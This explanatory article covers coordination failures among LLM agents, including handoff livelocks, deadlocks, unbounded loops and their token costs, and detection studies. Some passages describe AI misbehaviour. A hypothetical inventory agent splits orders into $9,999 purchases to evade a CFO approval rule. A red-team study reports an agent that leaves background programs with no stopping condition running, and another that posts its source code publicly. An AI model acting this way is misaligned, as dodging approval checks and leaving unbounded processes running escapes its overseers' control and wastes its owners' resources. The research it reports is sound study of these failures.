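# Coordination failures among AI agents, and why checks on single messages miss them

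## AI agents, their messages and the catalogue of joint failures

Coordination failures among AI agents are breakdowns that arise from the way several agents interact, and they can occur even when no single agent has made an obvious mistake. They matter more as organizations connect agents that used to work alone. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In their example, a human-resources agent processing a new employee has to coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up payroll. A company can test each of these agents thoroughly and still learn little about how they behave together.

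### Agents, tool calls and traces

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. On its own, it keeps no memory between requests and cannot act on anything. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it reads its context, writes text or calls a tool, and reads the result. The context is everything the software gives the model at each step, usually its instructions, the task and a record of earlier steps. A tool call is a structured request that the software carries out, such as a database query or an order to refund a payment.

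Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, write this loop down formally. At step t the agent receives an observation xₜ and holds a memory mₜ. From these it retrieves the relevant context, cₜ = φ(xₜ, mₜ). Reasoning and planning turn that context into an action uₜ, the tool returns a result oₜ, and the agent updates its memory:

mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ), where hₜ = (xₜ, uₜ, oₜ)

Because the updated memory feeds into the next step, an early event can shape everything the agent does later. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or act on a shared environment. One agent's action becomes part of another agent's observation, and the second agent's action comes back to the first, so the loop runs through two models that may have different instructions, tools and memories. A developer usually writes the instructions for each agent, but nobody writes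 the behavior of the combined loop, which follows from how those instructions fit together.

A message is one unit of output from one sender, either text to another agent or a tool call. An agent's trace is the ordered record of its messages and the results of its tool calls, written above as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. The joint trace combines the traces of all the agents in time order.

A message-level check is a filter or classifier that evaluates each message without access to the others. A programming handbook from Manning advises developers to wrap risky transfers between agents in guardrails of this sort, which validate the input or output of a step and then reject, retry or correct it. Such checks can stop a malformed account number or an abusive reply, but a check that receives only the message cannot distinguish a sentence an agent is sending for the first time from one it is sending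 for the fortieth. A trace monitor uses some or all of the history in its evaluation.

### Orchestrators, pipelines and peers

The arrangement of the agents determines what each one sees. In one arrangement, an orchestrator agent splits a task into parts, assigns them to specialist agents and assembles the results. Reid and colleagues point out that the specialists generally do not see the whole task, so they can't easily notice when the orchestrator has divided it poorly.

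In a pipeline, the developer fixes the order of work in advance. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) gives the example of a researcher, a writer and an editor, each working on the previous agent's output. The design is easy to follow, but the writer cannot ask the researcher for another source.

Agents that work as peers have no central controller. Reid and colleagues distinguish two kinds of peer group: a swarm, whose members communicate constantly and share one goal, and a task force, in which each agent has its own lasting job and deals with the others when their jobs overlap. Companies often create task forces without planning to, because each department deploys its own agent into the same environment. Reid and colleagues rate task forces as the most prone to agents working at cross purposes, because each agent's goal fits its department but may not fit the organization.

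In a handoff, one agent passes a task and its context to another. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes this from a design in which a manager calls specialists as tools. After a handoff, the specialist controls the conversation and is responsible for the reply to the user, whereas a manager that calls a specialist as a tool gets an answer back and remains responsible for the reply.

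In Microsoft's framework, the developer declares which agents may hand work to which others, and the software gives each agent one extra tool for every permitted recipient. To hand over a ticket, the model calls the tool for that recipient, which then receives the shared transcript and takes its turn. Developers can also let agents return work, so a writer agent that lacks a source can send the draft back to the researcher agent. In the Python version, every agent may hand work to every other unless the developer restricts handoffs. By default, the workflow returns control to the user when the active agent finishes a turn without calling a handoff tool, but this rule does not guarantee that such a turn will ever occur.

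### A ticket that nobody closes

A company might have a support agent and a billing agent that can hand work to each other. A customer writes that the company charged her twice for the same month and asks for the second payment back. The support agent's instructions send refunds to billing, so it summarizes the complaint accurately and hands the ticket over. The billing agent finds that the second charge comes from a duplicate account, which the customer opened by accident. Its instructions send account errors to support, so it explains the finding courteously and hands the ticket back. The customer still wants a refund, so the support agent's instructions send the ticket to billing again.

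Every message in this exchange is polite and correct. The customer does want a refund, a duplicate account did cause the problem, and each handoff follows the sender's instructions. A reviewer who read any one of these messages alone would approve it. Yet the customer gets neither her money nor an answer, and the company pays for each further round. Both agents end every turn with a handoff, so the framework never returns control to anyone outside the loop. This happens because the two agents' instructions, though each set makes sense separately, assign one kind of ticket to neither agent.

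This customer is invented, but developers know the pattern. Microsoft's *Use handoff orchestration* suggests avoiding handoff orchestration when "infinite handoff loops or excessive bouncing between agents" are hard to prevent. Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* describes loops in which agents repeatedly pass on tasks they cannot handle.

A coordination failure, like the one in the refund ticket, needs at least two agents and several turns, and each of its steps can look acceptable alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, similarly excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way in a single AI system. These criteria leave out much of what goes wrong when agents work in groups. An agent that invents a court case has failed by itself, and the other agents matter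 little until one of them builds an argument on the invented case. Deliberate attacks and secret collusion involve several agents, but they are left out too because the difficulty there is that someone is hiding a purpose, whereas the two agents holding up the refund are hiding nothing.

Engineers encountered failures of this kind before language models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites earlier work on accidents caused by interactions between several controllers, even though every component worked as designed. The paper concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

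### What MAST counted

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is the usual point of comparison for later catalogues of joint failures. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* because teams of agents often performed barely better than single agents on popular benchmarks, and nobody had a systematic account of why. With six expert annotators, they closely studied 150 traces and derived 14 failure modes in three groups.

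A taxonomy of this kind is only useful if different people apply it in the same way. The authors measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of judgments on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each labeled at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 0 means the agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.88, which is high for judgments about long and messy transcripts.

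Cemri and colleagues then extended the work to 1,642 annotated traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for assembling agents into teams. The kappa of 0.88 shows that trained people can agree on what the categories mean, but a language model labeled most of these traces, so the kappa is not direct evidence that each label in the larger collection is correct. The percentages below are shares of all the failures found in that collection.

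| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Step repetition (15.7%); unaware of termination conditions (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%); disobeying the role specification; loss of conversation history |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Reasoning–action mismatch (13.2%); conversation reset; failure to ask for clarification; task derailment; information withholding; ignoring another agent's input |
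| Task verification | 23.5% | Premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

Four modes account for just over half of the failures. In step repetition, an agent repeats work the team has already done. An agent that is unaware of termination conditions keeps going when the task should have ended. In a reasoning–action mismatch, an agent reasons its way to one step and takes another. An agent disobeys the task specification when it breaks a requirement of the task. Step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions together make up 28.1% of the recorded failures, and the customer's ticket would probably fall under both. MAST classifies both as system design issues, which fits the ticket, since its remedy also lies in the agents' instructions and the routes between them.

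These percentages may look quite different for current systems, because the models behind the traces, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. The classification also has a problem that newer models would not fix. Many of the 14 modes can occur in an agent working alone, which can repeat a step, lose track of its history, skip a check or act against its own reasoning. Even the largest mode in the group called inter-agent misalignment, the mismatch between reasoning and action, can occur without a second agent. The other modes in that group account for 19.1% of all failures.

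However, 19.1% is not a reliable estimate of the share of true coordination failures. Some of the remaining modes, such as task derailment, can also occur with a single agent. Conversely, a repeated step may happen because two agents keep prompting each other to repeat it, as the support and billing agents do. A MAST label records what went wrong in the trace but often doesn't show whether the interaction caused it. The taxonomy is therefore better evidence that these failures were common and recognizable than of how many required more than one agent.

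### Sorting by goals and sorting by mechanism

Hammond and colleagues start from the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, for instance between sellers who are supposed to compete. They add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these outcomes: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilizing dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Two of these are closely related to unintended failure: network effects, which include the spread of errors from agent to agent, and destabilizing dynamics, which include feedback loops and cyclical behavior.

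The division is useful because it separates failures that need different remedies. The support and billing agents serve the same company and apparently have the same goal, so their failure is miscoordination, and clearer routing would probably fix it. Clearer routing does little for agents whose goals diverge. Hammond and colleagues stress that making each agent faithful to the party it serves does not prevent conflict when those parties want different things.

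The boundary is less clear in practice than in the definitions, because one owner can give two agents incompatible targets. Reid and colleagues describe such a case in a retail company, where an inventory agent aims to keep products available and a cash-flow agent aims to keep little money tied up in stock. When a product occasionally sells out, the inventory agent raises its orders to hold a three-month buffer, and the cash-flow agent delays those orders. The inventory agent marks every order as critical, and the cash-flow agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for anything above $10,000. The inventory agent responds by splitting its purchases into orders of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and suffers both shortages and surpluses, while each agent meets its own performance measure. The two agents should have been on the same side given their owner's goal,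 but the targets that actually guide their behavior put them in conflict.

Mixed motive dynamics is the sixth failure mode that Reid and colleagues describe. Their catalogue sorts failures mainly by mechanism and covers only agents controlled by one organization. Its cases are hypothetical. They show how ordinary the separate steps of a failure can look, but they are not evidence of how often failures happen.

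In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's error becomes another agent's premise. For example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The procurement agent orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra to get them quickly. The production agent sees both the forecast and a confirmation that materials are on the way, so it rearranges the factory and books overtime. The logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouse space in three states. These other agents act competently on the number they received, but each action makes that number look better established to the next agent.

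A communication failure between agents can begin with a true statement. During a power outage, an agent that manages the electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that the equipment is out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to resume normal use. Demand surges and the substation fails again. A checker would find the grid agent's message technically accurate. The public announcement is false, but a checker would need to know the substation's condition to recognize that.

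Conformity bias is the tendency of agents to go along with what others in the group have already said. In a panel of agents planning a product launch, for example, one agent pushes early for a social-media campaign, and the others agree. Each agreement adds to the pressure on those that have not yet spoken, so a group can become confident of a claim that no member was very confident of at the start.

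Reid and colleagues use the term "deficient theory of mind" for an agent's failure to account for what other agents know or are about to do. In their example, a sales agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro game consoles and tells two other agents at once. One places huge orders, assuming prices will stay the same. The other raises prices by 250%. Either decision might have been sensible alone, but together they fill a warehouse with consoles that nobody will buy.

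Monoculture collapse fits the test least well. Five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, miss the same new scheme because the model misclassifies a particular pattern of language. The agents need not influence each other, and any one of them would have failed alone. The authors trace the problem to how the system was specified and contrast it with conformity bias, which works through interaction. Monoculture still matters indirectly for coordination failures, because it weakens a natural remedy, having one agent check another.

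### What newer models still get wrong

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison with MAST for judging how far these failures persist in stronger models. It covers more than 2,500 recorded runs across 488 scenarios, with models that include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The setting is also harder than MAST's. Each agent works in an isolated environment for its own principal, the person or organization it represents, and holds documents or permissions that the others cannot see. Some scenarios are cooperative, such as a legal team preparing a memorandum, and others set buyers against sellers.

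The paper derives 20 failure modes from the traces and groups them into four categories: discovery and delegation, grounding and consistency, verification, and conduct and fidelity. It also compares each mode with its closest match in MAST. Five occur in both settings. Six have a counterpart in MAST but become more severe when agents sit behind a boundary, and two change meaning when an agent answers to its own principal. Seven have no counterpart, including the case where two parties file records that should agree but don't.

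MAST's most frequent failure mode, step repetition, has no direct counterpart in the new catalogue, because Shekkizhar and colleagues regard it as a failure of a shared process, which their agents do not have. Their agents still get into loops when they keep asking other agents for material they have been told is unavailable. In teams that grow over time, this can spread until the whole team is making inquiries and nobody submits any work.

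One of their recorded runs resembles the hypothetical example of the customer's ticket. A coordinating agent processing an exception to a sales discount asked a legal specialist whether an official review existed, and to say so plainly if there was none. The specialist replied that there was one and gave its number and conditions, including a 7% cap on price increases at renewal. The question was clear and the answer was complete, but the coordinator never passed the record to the agent responsible for the customer database, and the run failed several of its final checks.

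The study also found no trace in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. This is consistent with the account of cascades that Reid and colleagues based on hypothetical cases, and it is stronger evidence because it comes from recorded behavior. However, much of the tagging was automated, with people verifying the consequential cases. The authors also tested each company's models mainly in software suited to them, which makes the effects of model and software hard to separate. For these reasons, they report which failures occur but decline to estimate rates, so the study does not replace the percentages in MAST, which are out of date.

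Together, the catalogues give nine kinds of failure that meet the test. Several of the names, such as deadlock and livelock, come from computer science, where they describe programs that run at the same time and obstruct each other. Examples in the table without a named source are variations on the customer's ticket.

| Failure | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Livelock | Agents keep acting but make no progress | Support and billing return the ticket to each other indefinitely |
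| Deadlock | Each agent waits for something another agent holds, so none can proceed | Billing will pay once support closes the duplicate account; support will close it once billing has paid |
| Crowding | Agents act at the same time on the same resource or market without allowing for each other | One agent orders consoles in bulk while another raises their price by 250% (Reid and colleagues) |
| Escalation | Each agent answers the other's last move with a stronger one | Delayed orders lead to "critical" labels, then to an approval rule, then to orders of $9,999 (Reid and colleagues) |
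| Circular dispute | A disagreement returns to positions already taken and rejected | Support and billing rule out a partial refund, settle on a full one, and then reopen the partial refund |
| Premature agreement | Agents adopt an early view and reinforce it without testing it | A planning panel falls in line behind a social-media campaign (Reid and colleagues) |
| Cascade | An error spreads because other agents accept it as valid input | A misread chart leads to materials, overtime and trucks for 105,000 units (Reid and colleagues) |
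| Compounding tool actions | Actions that are each permissible add up to a result nobody would approve | Billing refunds the second charge while support credits the same sum to the customer's account |
| Lost information | One agent learns something and does not pass it to the agent that must act on it | A legal review never reaches the agent that keeps the customer database (Shekkizhar and colleagues) |

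## Loops that do not end

The support and billing agents from the refund example can pass their ticket back and forth forever because three conditions hold. Each agent's output becomes the other's input. The software runs an agent whenever a message arrives for it, so every message produces another one. Nothing outside the two models limits the exchange, so it ends only if one of them happens to write something that ends it.

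In each round, the software adds one agent's handoff to the transcript and runs the other agent's model on the result. That model has to output something, and its instructions make another handoff the most likely output. The next round starts from a slightly longer transcript.

The second condition is easy to overlook, because a person can read a message and not answer. A language model that receives input always produces output, so a developer who wants an agent to stay silent has to provide a way for it to do so. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes one such method in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. By default, OpenClaw prompts each agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention. If the agent finds nothing, it answers with a fixed phrase, which OpenClaw discards.

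Without an arrangement like this, even a farewell can keep a conversation going. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's office, run by an agent named Claudius that reported to a second agent acting as chief executive. Both agents used the same underlying Claude model. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two had chatted all night and drifted from sales figures to "eternal transcendence". In the published excerpt, the chief executive announces an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius replies with an "ultimate final response and conclusion". Each message declared an end but also gave the other agent something to answer. By the agents' own account, the whole episode lasted 12 hours 47 minutes. Anthropic eventually dealt with the habit through more aggressive prompting, which makes such exchanges less likely but still relies on the models to end them.

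### Iteration, livelock and unbounded loops

Developers often want agents to repeat work. A writer agent and an editor agent that exchange a draft five times may be improving it each time. The difference from the refund ticket is whether the repeated work brings the task closer to completion. Whether a process is making progress is separate from whether it has a bound, meaning a fixed limit on turns, time, retries or spending that stops it whatever the models output.

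| | A bound applies | No bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| **The work progresses** | The editor may return the draft at most five times, and each draft is better | The editor returns the draft until it finds no more faults |
| **The work does not progress** | The ticket goes back and forth until the twentieth handoff, when the software passes it to a person | The ticket goes back and forth until somebody notices |

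In this table, the top row is useful iteration, the bottom row is livelock, and the right-hand column contains the unbounded loops. A developer can find an unbounded loop by reading the program before running it. Livelock depends on what happens during a run, and recognizing it requires some idea of what the agents were meant to achieve.

Livelock differs from both deadlock and simple repetition. The 2025 thesis *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* points out that agents in a livelock can try one evasive maneuver after another without ever returning to an earlier state.

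*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this can happen between language-model agents that share data. Agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. Suppose both values start at 16. If A goes first, x becomes 8 and then y becomes 4. If B goes first, y becomes 8 and then x becomes 4. In either case, both agents are then done.

Now suppose that both agents work at the same time, and that the software notifies each one whenever a value it relied on has changed, so it can correct its result. A sets x to 8. B reads the 8 and sets y to 4. A learns that y has changed and corrects x to 2, and B then corrects y to 1. The values keep halving and the run never ends. Every correction is right, given what the agent has just learned. No pair of values repeats, so a search for repeated states would not detect the loop.

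Lyu and colleagues trace the livelock to the lack of an order of precedence between the agents, which lets notifications flow in both directions and each agent's work keep undermining the other's. They solve this by ranking the agents at the start and sending notifications only from the earlier agent to the later one. If A ranks first, it sets x to 8 and leaves it there, B sets y to 4, and the run ends. Similarly, in the refund ticket, neither agent's instructions specify whose decision about the duplicate account is final.

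A livelock can also involve a new agent at every step. *LCM* (2026), a paper on managing the context of long-running agents, describes an agent that delegates its entire task to a new sub-agent with an identical prompt. The sub-agent does the same, creating an endless chain of agents that never do any work. The paper's remedy is to require each nested delegation to hand over strictly less than the delegating agent was responsible for. The task can shrink only so many times, so some agent eventually has to carry it out.

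### Telling progress from its absence

Software often misjudges whether agents are making progress. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyzes 147 recorded incidents on a commercial platform where agents write, test and repair software. The most common failure in delegated tasks was a series of actions that succeeded but no longer changed the outcome. In one incident, a verification agent made the same tool call, with the same content, 54 times in 11 minutes, until a person killed the run. Every call had succeeded, so none of the platform's several error-triggered safeguards responded.

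That agent was repeating itself alone, but another incident involved a loop between a repair process and an automated check. The check tested a finished service by calling it without the identity information it required. The service correctly rejected the call, and the check recorded the rejection as a defect. Because the fault was in the check, no repair to the service could have succeeded, but the platform sent the same finding back for repair six times over about an hour.

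The platform also made the opposite mistake of stopping repairs that were making progress. Its stall detector compared the identifiers reported by successive failed repair attempts. For one class of failure, the identifier was the name of the failing check, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none, so the detector was certain to declare a stall in the third round. In one run, it stopped the repair of a component that had gone from crashing to five failing tests and then to two, both caused by a single missing dictionary key. All six components were complete at that run's peak, but only three were complete at the end.

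These incidents come from one platform, and the team that built it also diagnosed them. For many of them, however, the team confirmed its diagnosis by removing the fix and watching the failure return, which is better evidence of the cause than a plausible explanation based only on a log.

### What a loop costs

Language models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. The cost of a loop grows faster than the number of turns, because an agent has to reread the whole transcript on every turn.

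Suppose that each turn starts with c tokens of fixed instructions and adds a message of m tokens to a transcript that both agents read. On the first turn, the model reads c tokens. On the second it reads c + m, on the third c + 2m, and on turn k it reads c + m(k − 1). Adding up the first n turns gives the total input:

n·c + m·n(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the second grows roughly with the square of that number. The table below assumes instructions of 2,000 tokens and messages of 300 tokens each, about the length of a short email.

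| Turns | Instructions read | History read | Total input | Text written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 13,500 | 33,500 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 367,500 | 467,500 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 1,485,000 | 1,685,000 | 30,000 |
| 200 | 400,000 | 5,970,000 | 6,370,000 | 60,000 |

With these numbers, the history becomes longer than the instructions at the fifteenth turn. Doubling the exchange from 100 turns to 200 raises the total input from about 1.7 million tokens to about 6.4 million, almost four times as much. By turn 200, the models have read more than 100 tokens for every token they have written.

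The cost of a loop depends on its number of turns, so its duration can be a poor guide to its cost. Two agents that post once an hour between them would take more than eight days to reach 200 turns. At the pace of the verifying agent that made 54 calls in 11 minutes, 200 turns would take about 40 minutes.

One common technique is caching, which reuses earlier computation for the unchanged part of the transcript. This reduces the computation needed for rereading, but the number of tokens stays the same. Another is to shorten or summarize old history. If the software limits the history to H tokens, the total input stays below n(c + H), which grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

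But shortening the history also removes an accidental limit on the exchange. In this example, a model with a 200,000-token context would run out of room after about 660 turns, having read some 67 million tokens in total. If the software keeps trimming the transcript, the exchange never reaches that point. The agents may also lose the record of earlier rounds, which they would need to notice that they were repeating themselves.

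### Searching programs for missing bounds

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on unbounded loops. It defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path can keep triggering costly or state-growing actions without an effective bound. A feedback path is a route through the program from the result of a step back to an earlier step. Costly actions include calls to models, tools and other agents, and a state-growing action adds to something that the next round will read, such as the message history. A loop can meet this definition and still end most of the time, because "infinite" here means that nothing guarantees it will end.

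One of the paper's examples comes from bisheng, an open-source project. The program calls a model in a loop that continues for as long as the model's output contains another tool call. Whenever that call is a web search, the program appends it to the message history and sends the longer history back to the model. The loop can exit if the model stops producing search calls, but that depends on the model's output, and the program sets no limit on calls or time, so the loop counts as unbounded.

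To find such cases automatically, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that analyzes a program's source code without running it. It first translates the code into a common list of facts that records where the program decides whether to continue, where it calls models, tools or agents, where its state grows, and where it sets limits. This translation is necessary because agent frameworks often hide loops. A developer may put two agents in a group chat, or declare that one step follows another, without writing any instruction that looks like a loop.

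The tool then connects these facts in a graph. An arrow from one node to another means the first can lead to the second, for example through a function call, a handoff or a retry after an error. For the refund ticket, one arrow would run from support to billing and another back to support.

To find cycles, IAL-Scan ignores the arrows that represent exits and looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where every node can be reached from every other. Any group with at least two nodes contains a cycle, as does a single node with an arrow to itself. The tool discards cycles that the agent can never enter, cycles that trigger nothing costly, and harmless kinds of loop, such as paging through search results.

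For each remaining cycle, the tool identifies what determines whether the cycle repeats, which might be a fixed rule, a model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then checks whether a limit applies to the cycle itself and not just to nearby code, because a limit on an inner call does not stop an outer cycle.

Suppose an evaluator agent asks a writer agent for a report, and the developer has limited the writer to 10 turns per request. The writer finishes within its limit, but the evaluator rejects the report and asks again. This counts as a new request, so the writer's count restarts from zero. After R rejections, the writer may have taken up to 10 × (R + 1) turns, and nothing limits R. Every request stays within the limit, but the total can grow with each rejection. To bound the whole cycle, the developer would have to limit the number of rejections, or the total turns, time or spending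 across all requests.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories of agent software written in Python. The graph analysis produced 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then filtered out the candidates that seemed harmless or properly limited, which left 74 findings. Two of the researchers reviewed each finding and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six were real cycles, but each had a working limit that the tool had failed to recognize, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

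| Pattern | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejection, without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycle without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the program without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

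Only 14 of the 68 loops are explicitly conversations among several agents. Many of the others, like the bisheng example, need just one agent, although some of the workflow and delegation loops may involve more. The study is therefore stronger evidence about missing bounds than about coordination failures.

The 47 affected projects make up about 0.7% of the sample. This share is low, perhaps partly because many frameworks set default limits, and IAL-Scan treats a loop as covered when such a limit applies to it. However, the figure probably understates the number of unbounded loops. The authors checked the extra alerts from two simpler methods and confirmed seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, including conversations without an effective turn limit. The filtering step also varied between runs. In two repeat runs, the graph analysis found the same 340 candidates, but the model kept only 64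 of the 68 confirmed loops in one run and 60 in the other.

More importantly, IAL-Scan shows that a program permits an endless loop, not that one has occurred, so the 0.7% figure doesn't estimate how often agents get stuck. The tool also deliberately excludes loops visible only in the meaning of the messages. If the company in the refund example capped its ticket at 100 handoffs, IAL-Scan would count the cycle as covered, but the agents could still pass the ticket back and forth 100 times and read about 1.7 million tokens without resolving anything. The study measures the right-hand column of the earlier table, and livelock is the bottom row.

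### Loops that developers have reported

Developers' complaints provide some evidence that such loops occur in running systems. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) identified 944 reports that concerned multi-agent behavior among 22,848 closed reports on the public issue trackers of 21 projects. Orchestration and execution problems were the largest category, at 22.0%.

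Within that category, the study separates three kinds of stopping failure. In an infinite execution loop, the agents have no valid condition for stopping. One developer reported that tasks kept repeating while the agent that was supposed to combine the results never ran. In a termination failure, the agents meet the stopping condition, but execution continues. For example, a user of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, found that ending the conversation on the receiving agent's side did not end the program. In premature termination, execution stops too early. In one case, a chain of agents stopped after the first one had finished.

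A termination failure requires a different repair from a missing stopping condition, because the developer has already written a stopping rule but the software does not apply it to every part of the system. One agent can be finished while another is still waiting to reply.

Rehman and colleagues do not count infinite loops separately. The two most frequent types in the category account for 62 and 40 reports, so at most 40 of the 944 reports can be about infinite loops. Such loops may be more common in practice, because people report only the problems they notice and decide to write up, and the study recorded only the first problem in each report.

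### Four attempts to start a loop

The fourth case study in *Agents of Chaos* is the clearest record of researchers trying to start such loops. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave a group of OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and storage, along with access to the chat service Discord. They invited twenty researchers to look for weaknesses over two weeks. The agents in the case study, Ash and Flux, both ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

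The case study began with a false alarm. Ash and Flux appeared to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. An exchange that someone keeps prompting can look just like one that sustains itself, and only a record of who sent what can distinguish them. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop, using requests from someone who did not own the agents.

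In the first attempt, the researcher asked Ash to check its files for recent changes and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one modified file, kept checking at growing intervals for about three minutes, and declared the files stable. The request included a stopping condition, and Ash applied it sensibly.

In the second attempt, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and to monitor that same file, so that every check would change the file. Ash wrote two small programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, started both in the background and announced that the setup was complete. Ash itself did not get caught in a loop, but neither program had a condition for stopping. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. It left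 the two programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

For the third attempt, Ash had to contact Flux on Discord and compare notes about recent projects. Flux saw its own earlier messages in the channel, thought they came from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Ash described the confusion accurately but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

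The fourth attempt most resembled the refund ticket. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages, each time giving an opinion and asking something further. Every message therefore required a reply, and the instruction set no stopping point. The agents talked for about an hour and designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Both agents then shut down their relay jobs without being told to. The study originally reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, but the authors now say it lasted about an hour and give no token count.

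The corrected figure weakens the case for runaway conversations. The agents' own actions ended both exchanges between Ash and Flux, even though the instructions for the second were designed to keep it going. But four attempts with one model cannot show how often that would happen, and agents in Anthropic's shop had conversations that lasted all night.

The missing stopping condition also caused trouble that nobody was trying to provoke. During setup, the researchers told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. They first asked the agent to devise its own way of keeping track of its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages.

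The two background programs from the second attempt were the least likely to end on their own. A model writes every turn of a conversation between agents, so there is always some chance that one agent will write something that ends it. Once Ash had started the programs, they no longer depended on a model's output and would run until someone shut them down.

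## Agents that block or crowd each other

Unlike livelock, which keeps agents busy, deadlock stops them altogether. The refund ticket would deadlock if billing and support each had a rule to wait until the other had dealt with the duplicate account. Each rule makes sense, and a company might well adopt both. Either agent could truthfully report that it was waiting for the other, but neither would ever act.

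### Five philosophers and five forks

In *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, Edsger Dijkstra (1971) described deadlock through a puzzle that textbooks still use. Five philosophers sit around a table and alternate between thinking and eating. Each needs two forks to eat, but there is only one fork between each pair of neighbors, so neighbors can never eat at the same time.

An obvious program for each philosopher is to wait for the left fork and take it, wait for the right fork and take it, eat, and put both down. This fails if all five get hungry at once and each takes the left fork. If the philosophers are numbered 0 to 4 and each left fork has its philosopher's number, philosopher 0 holds fork 0 and waits for fork 1, which philosopher 1 holds while waiting for fork 2, and so on around to philosopher 4, who waits for fork 0. None of them puts down a fork before eating, so they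 all wait forever.

In *System Deadlocks* (1971), Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani identified four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. A designer can therefore prevent deadlock by removing any one of them, though each remedy has a drawback.

| Condition | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only one agent can use a resource at a time | Let agents share it | Impossible for some resources, such as a file that an agent is changing |
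| Agents keep what they hold while waiting for more | Make each agent request everything at once | Resources may sit unused for long periods |
| Nobody can take a resource from its holder | Make an agent give up what it holds if it cannot get the rest | Convenient only if the agent can easily save and restore its work |
| The waiting agents form a circle | Number the resources and make agents take them in increasing order | Every agent has to follow the order |

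With numbered forks, philosophers 0 to 3 still start on the left, but philosopher 4, who sits between forks 4 and 0, has to start on the right. If all five reach out at once, philosophers 0 and 4 both reach for fork 0, and one of them waits empty-handed. If philosopher 4 waits, fork 4 stays on the table, so philosopher 3 can take it and eat. At a round table, a fixed order amounts to having one philosopher behave differently from the rest.

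Dijkstra's later note *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem* explains why the rule also works in other arrangements. If someone waits forever for fork p, its holder must also be waiting forever for some fork q. Everyone takes forks in increasing order, so q is greater than p. The holder of q must be waiting for a still higher number, and so on until the numbers run out. Somebody in the chain therefore has every fork they need and will finish.

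Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no deterministic program can rule out deadlock if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state and have no central coordinator. If they act in rounds, with one action each per round, philosophers who begin a round in the same position also end it in the same position. If one philosopher ever held both forks, all five would, which is impossible because they would need ten forks and there are only five.

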